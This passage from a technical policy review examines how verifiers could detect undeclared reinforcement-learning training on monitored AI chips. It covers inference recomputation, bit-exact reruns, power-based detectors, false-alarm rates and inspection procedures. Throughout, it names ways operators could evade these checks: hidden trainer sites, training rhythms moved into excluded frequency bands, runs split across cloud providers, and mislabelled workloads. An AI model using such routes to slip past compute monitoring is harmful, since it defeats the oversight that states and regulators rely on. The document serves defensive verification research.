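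Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They also tested a second method, in which the operator saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal results for the verifier to compare. The table gives the approximate number of tokens needed for nearly perfect detection at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Departure from the declared setup | Comparing tokens | Comparing fingerprints |
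|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 300 | 2–4 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | cannot detect |
| Stored conversation rounded to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |

The threshold must be loose enough to pass every setup that counts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different chips, the token method could no longer reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in the largest model, though a score that gave more weight to rare, large disagreements could. For the same model, one ordinary software package differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit setting did. They left that package out of the main results and said that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable, which the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate.

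Sampling software also complicates recomputation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a program that skips the random draw when only one candidate token is left. If the verifier's program doesn't skip it too, the two programs will use different random numbers from then on.

Any tolerance also leaves room for outputs that the declared model didn't generate. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer estimates that these could make up about 1% of a server's output with current prototypes. That would be enough to include the most useful rollouts of an undeclared model, so Clymer wants the figure below 0.01%.

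### Matching every bit

It may be possible to do without the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that rounding errors in unmodified inference software are almost always repeatable. Repeated runs agreed in every bit when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the model is divided among chips
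- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The content of the other requests made no difference, so the verifier wouldn't need to see other customers' text. The main exceptions were a few programs in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the models tested, used such a program.

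Cankaya also wrote software that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values in one attention block, a component of each layer. A verifier could therefore check the operator's work without owning the same type of chip.

The computation required looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. If the verifier wants a result every day, three ordinary server processors could do the raw arithmetic, but imitating the chip's rounding would raise that to at least 30. Cankaya concludes that tens to hundreds of processors are enough. The most pessimistic case, with ten times as many requests and much longer texts, requires about 2,750 processors,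 which is still small compared with a large data centre.

With exact matching, numerical noise could no longer explain a mismatch, so only sampling would limit how reliably a check detects hidden data. The sample of 32,000 records would expose misreporting of 0.01% with 96% probability, which is about the threshold Clymer asked for. But a single mismatch would have to count as evidence, so an honest operator that recorded the wrong number of simultaneous requests would also fail the check. Cankaya ran the experiments on rented chips under controlled conditions, so the results don't give an error rate for a busy data centre.

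### Accounting for the rest of the chip

A match does not show what else the chip did. To test whether declared inference accounts for the 95% of capacity that Clymer asks for, the verifier would rerun a sample of requests, measure the chip time and memory they need, and compare the total with the site's capacity.

Chip time is a better unit for this comparison than arithmetic, because the measurements described earlier suggest that a generator chip can be fully occupied with honest decode while performing around 1% of the operations it is capable of. Chip time depends on how many requests the operator processed together, which the record required for exact matching would show.

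Rounding could also help check that record, because an undeclared request in the same batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which can alter the declared outputs. However, Cankaya found that during prefill, the number of simultaneous requests stopped affecting the results once texts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, so extra work could go unnoticed alongside long prompts. Some newer software gives the same result for any number of requests, which makes recomputation easier but means that rounding no longer reveals undeclared requests.

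Honest sites also have idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, gives an example disclosure in which 7% of a company's compute is idle. That alone would exceed Clymer's 5%. The verifier would have to keep the spare chips busy with a task it can check, such as the memory test described earlier, or confirm that they are switched off.

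### After the first update

Only the first rollouts of a reinforcement learning run come from the permitted model. After that, the generators use weights that the trainer has changed. If the operator declares their output as ordinary inference, the rerun will use the permitted model's weights, and its outputs should disagree with the declared ones. *Qwen-CUA* made 1,000 updates and allowed rollouts to lag by at most four updates, so more than 99% of its rollouts came from changed weights. If such rollouts made up 1% of a site's answers and each one failed the check, a sample of 300 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

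Unlike the power and current detectors, this check works on generator chips, and it doesn't matter how rarely the updates happen.

The smallest change that recomputation can detect depends on the tolerance. With exact matching, almost any update should show. Miahi and Belilovsky's runs changed only 1% of the weights per update, but in a 70-billion-parameter model that would be 700 million weights. A LoRA adapter is much smaller than the model, but one applied to every large matrix alters nearly every intermediate result.

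The answer is less certain if the check allows a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues tested changes to number formats, temperature and the random seed, none of which is the same as fine-tuning. A rough calculation suggests that one update disturbs the weights far less than 4-bit rounding, which shifts them by about 10% of their typical size. If an update moves 1% of the weights by 0.5% each, the root-mean-square change over all the weights is √0.01 × 0.5% = 0.05%, which is 200 times smaller than the change from rounding. This comparison probably overstates how hard an update is to detect, because training targets changes that affect the model's answers, while rounding errors are haphazard.

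The number of tokens needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of its effect, so a change with a tenth of the effect of 4-bit rounding would take about 30,000 tokens instead of 300, and one with a hundredth would take 3 million. Even 3 million tokens is a few thousand ordinary answers, which a verifier could collect over a run of several days. But more text helps only while the effect is larger than the differences between honest setups, which don't average out. The first few updates would therefore be the hardest to detect, though they are also the ones from which the operator has gained least.

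Fingerprints of internal results would detect a small change sooner, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, so text from any source can pass. Cankaya's exact comparison of internal results has the same limit. In both cases, the verifier also has to reproduce the choice of each token, including the random part, to show that the declared model wrote the text.

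The operator's declaration can also be true and still describe a violation. An operator could register each new version of the weights as a separate model and pass every rerun. A ban on further training therefore needs a fixed list of approved weights, identified by their hashes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes among its goals a rule that only listed models may run. Companies that serve customized models would have to list every customer's adapter. This would be a burden, but the list would also help reveal training, since an adapter that changed every few minutes would look very much like reinforcement learning.

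### Genuine outputs put to another use

Recomputation can't detect the training in the earlier example, where ninety chips run an approved model as declared while ten undeclared chips learn from its answers. As long as the ninety keep the approved weights, their declaration is true and their outputs match the recomputed ones.

With this route, answers from the original weights eventually become too stale for the training systems described earlier, which accept rollouts at most 4 to 16 updates old. A developer could still select the best answers and teach another model to imitate them. Recomputation therefore prevents the repeated cycle in which each improved model produces the training material for the next, but it doesn't prevent the first round.

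Several permitted activities leave the same records as that first round:

- Evaluation has a model attempt a fixed set of problems, often many times each, and scores the attempts automatically.
- Companies have models write synthetic data, then filter the results and keep the best. An agreement may allow this for testing or for small models.
- Internal agents spend long sessions writing code, running it and reading the results, as they would in an agentic rollout.

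A verifier could read the prompts and might become suspicious of eight attempts at each of 50,000 programming problems. But a company choosing between two models would have good reason to run the same job.

Limits on the amount of outgoing data don't help much either, because text is compact. At four bytes per token, the text from a thousand updates of Yao and He's run would fit on a laptop. Operators also have a legitimate reason to send text out, because customers pay for it. Taps of the kind that Cankaya and colleagues propose can ensure that text leaves only in a form the verifier can examine later, but they can't control what the recipient does with it. The agreement could require operators to name the recipients of large batches or to keep internal outputs on monitored machines, and a verifier could check both. A customer that passes the text on would defeat either rule.

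### The hidden trainer

Recomputation covers only declared chips, so a developer could still break the rules by using undeclared chips to train on genuine outputs. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates whether electricity grid records could reveal small hidden sites in the United States.

Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft treaty would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kW with their servers and cooling. That is roughly 20 times the average draw of an American household, so they are unlikely to be in a house. About 943,000 commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but most use far less at night, whereas a training site runs around the clock. Of 796 buildings in a measured sample that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a load as steady as a training site's.

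Searches on this scale have a precedent in British Columbia. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using about 20 to 40 kW. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A site that shares the meter of a much larger business is harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit the possible hosts. For many of the networks of hidden sites that Parshall considers, finding at least one site would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make, around 30,000 a year. For a 95% chance of finding one, inspectors need to visit about 3% of the possible hosts if the network has 100 sites, and 95% if it has only one.

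Reinforcement learning makes the single site plausible because the trainer can be small. In Yao and He's run, it was one server with eight B200 chips, which by Parshall's figures is equivalent to about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kW with cooling. That would be only slightly above the treaty's registration threshold, and a fraction of the hidden capacity that Clymer thinks a state could have. The generators could operate openly and pass every check as long as they ran the approved weights.

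### Asking what the inference is for

The remaining option is to make the operator declare the purpose of its inference and then audit the declaration. Dean and Larsen, who write for the AI Futures Project, propose this for AI companies. Each company would log the user, time, model and data for all its chip-hours. For inference, the log would also record whether the output feeds into training. For research jobs, it would list the code, the datasets, and any agents or further jobs that those jobs started.

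The company would then sort its workloads by whether they advance AI capabilities, with help from AI and human reviewers. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the example without any restriction, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Dean and Larsen count part of the customers' share, 2% of total compute, as capabilities work because the company later trains on the outputs. They therefore classify inference by its use, which cannot be determined by measuring a chip.

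Their category of internal inference includes evaluations, coding agents and reinforcement learning rollouts, which recomputation can't tell apart. The labels help because a training job lists its datasets, and an auditor should be able to trace those back to the inference that produced them. If the log labels a batch of answers as an evaluation but a later training job lists it as a dataset, the two entries contradict each other. A false label can also bring legal liability if the company has to put the figures in its financial reports, as Dean and Larsen recommend.

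They say that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and list mislabelled research and the use of outside compute among the attacks that worry them most. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%. In the post that announced the plan, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI research by AI itself) by roughly a year. An error of 6% may be acceptable for such a cap, but it is too large for finding a single reinforcement learning run. The *Qwen-CUA* run, for example, used 512 chips for five days, which is 1.8% of the chip time that a company with 10,000 chips has in a fortnight.

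An audit also covers only the compute in the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such disclosures, because the obvious way to evade it is to use compute that nobody effectively monitors. This is a larger problem between rival states than for companies. An American company's staff can report a false label to a regulator, and its executives can face penalties. Foreign inspectors have less access to the staff and can't punish anyone, so they would have to rely more on the taps and on the search for hidden chips.

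### The argument over verifying inference first

Some researchers want to focus first on proving that monitored chips run only permitted inference, and leave checking permitted training for later. The plan *AI 2040* recommends this order. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says verification should be able to prove, for example, that certain compute is doing inference and not training.

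Starting with inference makes technical sense because the weights are fixed, each request can be checked separately, and Cankaya's results suggest that exact reruns are practical. Training is harder to repeat because the backward pass more often uses programs that add numbers in a varying order. Cankaya didn't test the backward pass. *OVIG* (2026) describes bit-for-bit replay as difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed, and compares gradients within a tolerance instead. *ReplayAudit* (2026) checks fine-tuning by keeping a sealed record of each step and rerunning selected intervals. Training may become easier to repeat, since DeepSeek already uses repeatable methods for it at large scale.

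Checks on inference would also make a treaty to pause training politically easier to sign. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, observes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the verification tools aren't ready, so such a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inference checks would let the data centres reopen.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated pause on training. Verifying training itself, for instance by checking that a run stays below an agreed amount of computation, would allow some training to continue. If governments want a limit instead of a pause, a field that had built only inference-only checks would have little to offer them.

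The two positions are closer than the title of Lui's essay suggests. Lui accepts that verifying training is arguably more demanding, and doesn't call inference-only verification useless or want work on it to stop. *AI 2040* treats verified training as the next stage. Clymer is hopeful about checks on inference but concedes that the existing prototypes would probably not slow reinforcement learning.

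Lui's warning matters more for reinforcement learning. Under a rule that permits some post-training, an operator could declare a run, save each version of the weights, and let the verifier rerun both the rollouts and the updates, which would put the purpose of the rollouts on record. An operator has no reason to create such a record under a rule that permits only inference, so the verifier has to work out what the rollouts are for, even though evaluations, agents and datasets all look alike. Under either rule, the verifier still has to find undeclared chips.

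## From laboratory accuracy to a working alarm

A false-positive rate of a few percent is a good result in a laboratory test with thousands of windows. But a large data centre produces millions of windows a day, nearly all from permitted work, so the same rate would produce far more false alarms than the few that inspectors can follow up.

### False alarms across 10,000 chips

Suppose a verifier runs Rahman and Tajdari's detector on 10,000 chips and gets a verdict on each chip every 30 seconds. That is 2,880 verdicts per chip per day, or 28.8 million across the site. At the published false-positive rate of 3.06%, a completely honest site would produce about 880,000 false flags a day, and about 306 of its chips would be flagged at any moment.

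The detector outputs a probability of training, so the verifier can raise the threshold without refitting the detector. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting and accept more false positives. With this many chips, a regulator would probably have to accept more misses instead.

Another option is to raise an alarm only after several flags in a row. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Let N be the number of verdicts a day, f the false-positive rate, and r the chance that one false flag is followed by another on the same chip. If an alarm needs k flags in a row, then

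false alarms a day = N × f × (1 − r) × r^(k−1)

With independent errors, r is just f, or 3.06%. The table compares this with two cases in which errors come in runs.

| Flags in a row needed | Errors independent | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850,000 | 440,000 | 88,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 110,000 | 71,000 |
| 5 | about 1 | 28,000 | 58,000 |
| 10 | practically none | 860 | 34,000 |

Nobody has published r for a busy data centre, but the available evidence suggests errors cluster. In Kimpson's recordings, the signature check flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. The classifier that flagged every window of permitted prefill is a more extreme case. A chip that reads long documents all day would set it off all day, so requiring more flags before raising an alarm would not clear the chip.

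Requiring repeated flags also makes some training harder to catch. In the 8-billion-parameter *CantoneseLLM v2* run, each cycle included about 89 seconds of work other than generation. A stretch that short touches at most four 30-second windows, so a rule that needs five flags in a row would never respond to it. A rule that counts flags over several hours would work better for reinforcement learning.

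Kimpson's monitor already combines several windows. It starts an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are flagged and ends it after five unflagged windows in a row. Each window is 5 seconds long and starts one second after the previous one, so three in a row cover only 7 seconds and their results are far from independent. With this rule, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

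Even that figure is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate during busy serving, because the one alarm came while the chip was idle and only 0.475 of the 8.8 hours were declared decode. When a monitor raises no alarms in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T an hour, at 95% confidence. For 0.475 hours the limit is 6.3 an hour, which would mean 1.5 million false alarms a day across the site. Kimpson's comparison classifier did raise alarms at that rate, with three in the same 0.475 hours.

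To show that the whole site would have fewer than ten false alarms a day, a verifier would need about 72,000 chip-hours of permitted serving without an alarm. Collecting them would take eight years on one chip or three days on a thousand, so a cloud company could run the test easily, but a laboratory with one instrumented card could not.

### How likely a flagged chip is to be training

The meaning of a flag also depends on how rare training is. If a share s of the chips is training, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest, then

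probability that a flagged chip is training = s × d / [s × d + (1 − s) × f]

If 10 of the site's 10,000 chips were secretly training, a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's published error rates would flag 9.9 of them on average, along with 306 chips that were not training. A flagged chip would therefore have about a 3% chance of being used for training, compared with 97.4% for a flagged window in their test, where training was common.

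A second flag on the same chip would raise the probability to 51% and a third to 97%, but only if the errors are independent. If the 306 false flags always fall on the same chips, because those chips run a permitted workload that resembles training, the probability stays at 3% however many times a chip is flagged.

The result is very different when a whole site breaks the rules. In Reflection AI's largest configuration, 18% of the chips were trainers. If the detector worked as well on them as on ordinary training, and classified the generators as inference, about 88% of flagged chips would be trainers. An inspector could also compare the total number of flagged chips with the site's normal level. A jump from about 306 to 2,000 would be obvious, whereas ten extra would be hard to distinguish from daily variation.

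### One verdict for a whole run

A reinforcement learning run lasts for days or weeks, so the verifier does not have to decide from a few seconds of data. At Yao and He's pace of one update every 22 minutes, a two-week run has about 900 cycles. Over that time, a weak test that flagged 10% of training cycles and 1% of similar stretches of honest work would raise about 90 flags for a trainer and about nine for an honest operator.

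Kimpson and colleagues worked out a formal version for their simulated site meter. The detector scores each five-minute recording and compares the score with those of 5,000 honest recordings:

p = (1 + number of honest recordings that score at least as high) / 5,001

It then converts p into a measure of evidence, e = 1/(2√p), and multiplies the e values together as recordings come in. An alarm sounds when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical honest recording has p = 0.5 and e = 0.71, so it shrinks the product. A recording that scores above all 5,000 has e = 35, and two of those in a row are enough for an alarm. For honest work, e averages 1, which limits the chance of a false alarm to one in 1,000 however long the verifier watches.

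In the simulation, the operator trained from the first minute. If a site first spends four weeks on honest work, the product becomes so small that, by the formula above, the alarm would go off about a day and a half after training begins, even with the strongest possible evidence, and much later with weaker evidence. So the verifier would have to restart the test regularly. With a daily restart, one honest site could have up to a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and 500 such sites could produce one every two days, which inspectors could handle.

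The same method could in principle work for single chips. With 10,000 separate tests, the threshold would have to rise from 1,000 to 10 million to keep the site-wide false-alarm rate at one in 1,000. At the strongest evidence, this would delay the alarm for a training chip only slightly, from two windows to five.

However, the guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site's false alarms could be correlated, for example through a background load that persists for weeks. A permitted job that resembles training would then add evidence of training in every window, just as actual training does. They recommend calibrating the test on the site's own recordings, which again raises the problem of making sure those recordings can be trusted.

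They also suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, an idea from gravitational-wave astronomy. The A100 they measured has one at 0.31–0.45 Hz, which its own power management produces. A list would remove some repeated false alarms, but an operator who knew which bands it excluded could move their training rhythm into one of them.

### What the tests leave out

None of the three studies of detection on chips describes a reinforcement learning workload. The closest are Kimpson's hidden episodes, in which fine-tuning alternated with inference in stretches of 5 to 240 seconds. A chip that alternates between rollouts and updates behaves roughly this way. But the model was tiny, the updates were frequent, and the inference always came from the declared model.

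| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | none | none | none |
| Largest system | 8 chips in one server | 1 chip | 1 chip |
| Permitted language-model work | many models, no multi-user serving | prefill only | decode and prefill of one small model |
| Evader that adapts to the detector | five rounds, the last with full knowledge of the detector | none | none |

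Mixed serving for many users matters most for the false-positive rate. A real site handles short chats, long documents and agents on the same chips, and the mixture changes by the hour. *LLM-PowerTrace* partly covers these conditions, with power readings taken ten times a second during serving runs with 1 to 256 simultaneous requests and others that replay recorded user traffic. It reports that power changes fastest at a medium number of simultaneous requests and more slowly once the chip reaches its power limit. Testing only at full load would therefore miss the conditions in which power varies most during permitted inference.

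All three studies used only Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari say chips from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon still need testing. Huawei's chips would be hard to leave out of an agreement with China, but they may not have counters equivalent to the Nvidia ones a detector was fitted to.

Larger clusters could make detection easier or harder. Training across many servers adds network traffic and synchronized pauses, which give a detector more signals to use. But a split system uses most of its chips for generation, which has no backward pass to detect. Neither current-probe study tested a single probe on several chips at once, which a verifier might need to do to keep costs down.

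The hardest problem is an evader who adapts to the detector. No one yet knows whether a detector's resistance to evasion carries over to new disguises, or whether an evader who knows how the detector works will always escape it. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds of testing against such an evader to find out.

### The missing reinforcement learning experiment

Newer work measures power during reinforcement learning, but for other purposes. Sharma and colleagues measured it to save energy. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes power readings from two runs of about 26 hours each on a single chip. The readings are 15 seconds apart, which is too far apart for any of the detectors described here. The runs also used only one prompt per update and sent the answers to an outside service for scoring, so their rhythm differs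 from that of a large run.

A useful experiment would compare reinforcement learning with serving on the same model, chips and software, so that a detector could not succeed merely by recognising a different program. It would need at least these runs:

| Run | Do the weights change? | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the same prompts, with answers of the same length | No | False positives on the closest honest match |
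| Repeated, scored attempts at test problems | No | False positives on evaluation |
| Mixed traffic from many users | No | False positives on ordinary serving |
| Alternating system, full training and LoRA | Yes | Whether long gaps between updates hide them |
| Split system, full training and LoRA | Yes | Detection on trainers and on generators |
| Both jobs at once on every chip, full training and LoRA | Yes | Whether rollouts mask the backward pass |

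*CTRL* describes the last layout. For the first row, researchers could adapt a method from *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which replayed 192 recorded agent sessions offline to measure how fast the chips could generate text. A replay like this involves no training but produces nearly the same load as the rollouts.

Generators and trainers must be scored separately. In a split system with three generators for each trainer, a detector that caught every trainer and no generator would have an overall detection rate of 25%, which would hide both facts. The detection rate for generators should be compared with the rate at which the detector flags replayed serving. If the two rates are equal, the detector has found no sign of reinforcement learning on the generators, however high the rates are.

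The recordings should cover whole cycles and mark when each phase starts and ends. Besides generation and training, Sharma and colleagues list the computation of token probabilities and the transfer of new weights as phases that can have their own power demands. Researchers could record chip counters, supply current, network traffic and total power at the same time to find out which ones add information to the others. A run that performs every update and then discards it would also help separate the signs of computing an update from the signs of using changed weights.

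About 100 cycles per run would be enough to estimate a detection rate to within 10 percentage points, provided the cycles are fairly independent. At 22 minutes per cycle, each run would take 37 hours. On 32 chips, the number Yao and He used, that is about 1,200 chip-hours. The six reinforcement learning runs and a matched replay for each would need roughly 14,000 chip-hours in total. The language-model experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* used about 21,000, and included both an alternating system for mathematics and a split one for agents. An ordinary research project could therefore run this test, though measuring rare false alarms would need the much longer serving test described above.

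The test would also include disguised runs. The testers should fit the detector with one class of disguise left out at a time, and do the same for models and layouts, since an operator can choose all three. A separate team with full knowledge of the detector should then design new disguises, and the results should include how much each one slows learning. Token throughput is not enough to measure this, because stale rollouts or fewer updates could leave throughput unchanged and still produce a worse model.

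### Training split between cloud providers

An operator can also divide a run so that no single company sees all of it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find such runs by pooling customer records. "Structuring" is a term from finance, where it means splitting a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

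Their method has two stages. First, each provider compares a job with three thresholds: its total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its servers. The provider classifies a job that exceeds all three thresholds as training, and one that exceeds only some of them as "potentially training". The second stage collects all such jobs from one customer across providers. It combines jobs that follow one another, and parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined job is too large or too fast, the method marks the customer "to-be-inspected".

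Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to misses. They expect fewer than ten providers and only a few customers able to pay for a frontier model, so extra inspections would be affordable. That reasoning works for large pretraining runs but not for reinforcement learning. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest a first threshold a hundred times lower, at 10^24. The same margin below the draft treaty's post-training ceiling gives 10^21, which 16 H100s could reach in about nine hours at peak speed. Nearly every company that serves a model would then be classed as "potentially training".

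The data threshold works better. Seferis and Fist would set it at the size of the model times the number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude. For the 70-billion-parameter model and 1,000 updates, a thousandfold reduction gives 140 GB. A LoRA run would exceed this threshold because it would send about 400 GB of adapters to each copy of the model. But the text from 1,000 updates of Yao and He's run is only about 92 GB, so someone who rented chips to generate genuine answers and trained on them elsewhere could stay below the threshold.

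They acknowledge that the method fails if the parts of a run exchange almost no data. They also argue that disguises can only add activity, never reduce the computation or bandwidth that training needs. That assumption is no longer safe for bandwidth, because Miahi and Belilovsky cut the data in each reinforcement learning update by a factor of 130 without losing any information. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a similar warning about pretraining, citing INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose sites synchronized only every 38 minutes.

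Pooling records also requires companies to share sensitive information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers detection fairly straightforward within one provider and much harder across several, partly because sharing customer data raises commercial and antitrust concerns. It calls for a system that lets providers compare records without revealing them. To detect reinforcement learning split between providers, such a system would have to link a customer's training at one provider to what looks like ordinary inference at another, where the customer may use a different name.

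### What inspectors do after an alarm

Nuclear safeguards offer a model for the next step. The IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear sites, distinguishes several kinds of visit in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). In routine inspections, some of which take place at random or without notice, inspectors compare a state's reports with records and measurements. Under an additional agreement, they can request access to further places to resolve a question or inconsistency. If the state's explanations remain inadequate, the agency can carry out a special inspection after consulting the state.

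A verifier of AI chips could follow the same order, and start with the cheapest checks:

1. Software compares the alarm with the operator's log and the other sensors, and closes it if, for example, the chip was loading a declared model.
2. The operator explains what the chip was doing and provides the stored traffic for that period, which the verifier checks against the hashes it already holds.
3. The verifier reruns some of the chip's outputs and compares its weights with the approved ones.
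4. Inspectors visit the site, and any other site linked to it, if the earlier steps leave the question open.

The third step matters most for reinforcement learning because it could confirm a case on a generator chip when power and current measurements cannot. It needs the recomputation and memory-reading tools described earlier, some of which do not yet exist in a form that two rival states would trust.

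Time is a bigger problem with AI chips than in nuclear inspections. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for the extra access, and at least two hours if inspectors are already on the site. An operator can stop a training job and erase a chip's memory in seconds. Inspectors would arrive too late unless the evidence was saved automatically by the time the alarm sounded. Nuclear inspectors use a related method at some fuel plants, where the operator submits its data almost in real time and does not know when an inspection will follow.

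The IAEA also inspects several sites at once, so that a state cannot move material from one to another and have it counted twice. Computing jobs are far easier to move than uranium, so an alarm at one data centre should prompt checks at every site that exchanges data with it. The agency lets a state protect commercial and security secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. Reruns in a sealed facility would similarly let inspectors reach a conclusion without exposing model weights or customers' text.

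Inspectors' time limits how many alarms can reach the last step. The IAEA can spend at most 50 person-days a year on routine inspection of a nuclear reactor. If a site with 10,000 chips had the same allowance and each visit took one inspector a day, inspectors could visit about once a week. At Kimpson's single-chip rate, the site would produce about 190,000 alarms a week, so the automatic checks would have to clear all but one of them. They would also have to avoid dismissing the real case, and no published test has measured whether they can. Some visits should go to randomly chosen chips that have raised no alarm, because that is the only way to learn what the monitor misses.
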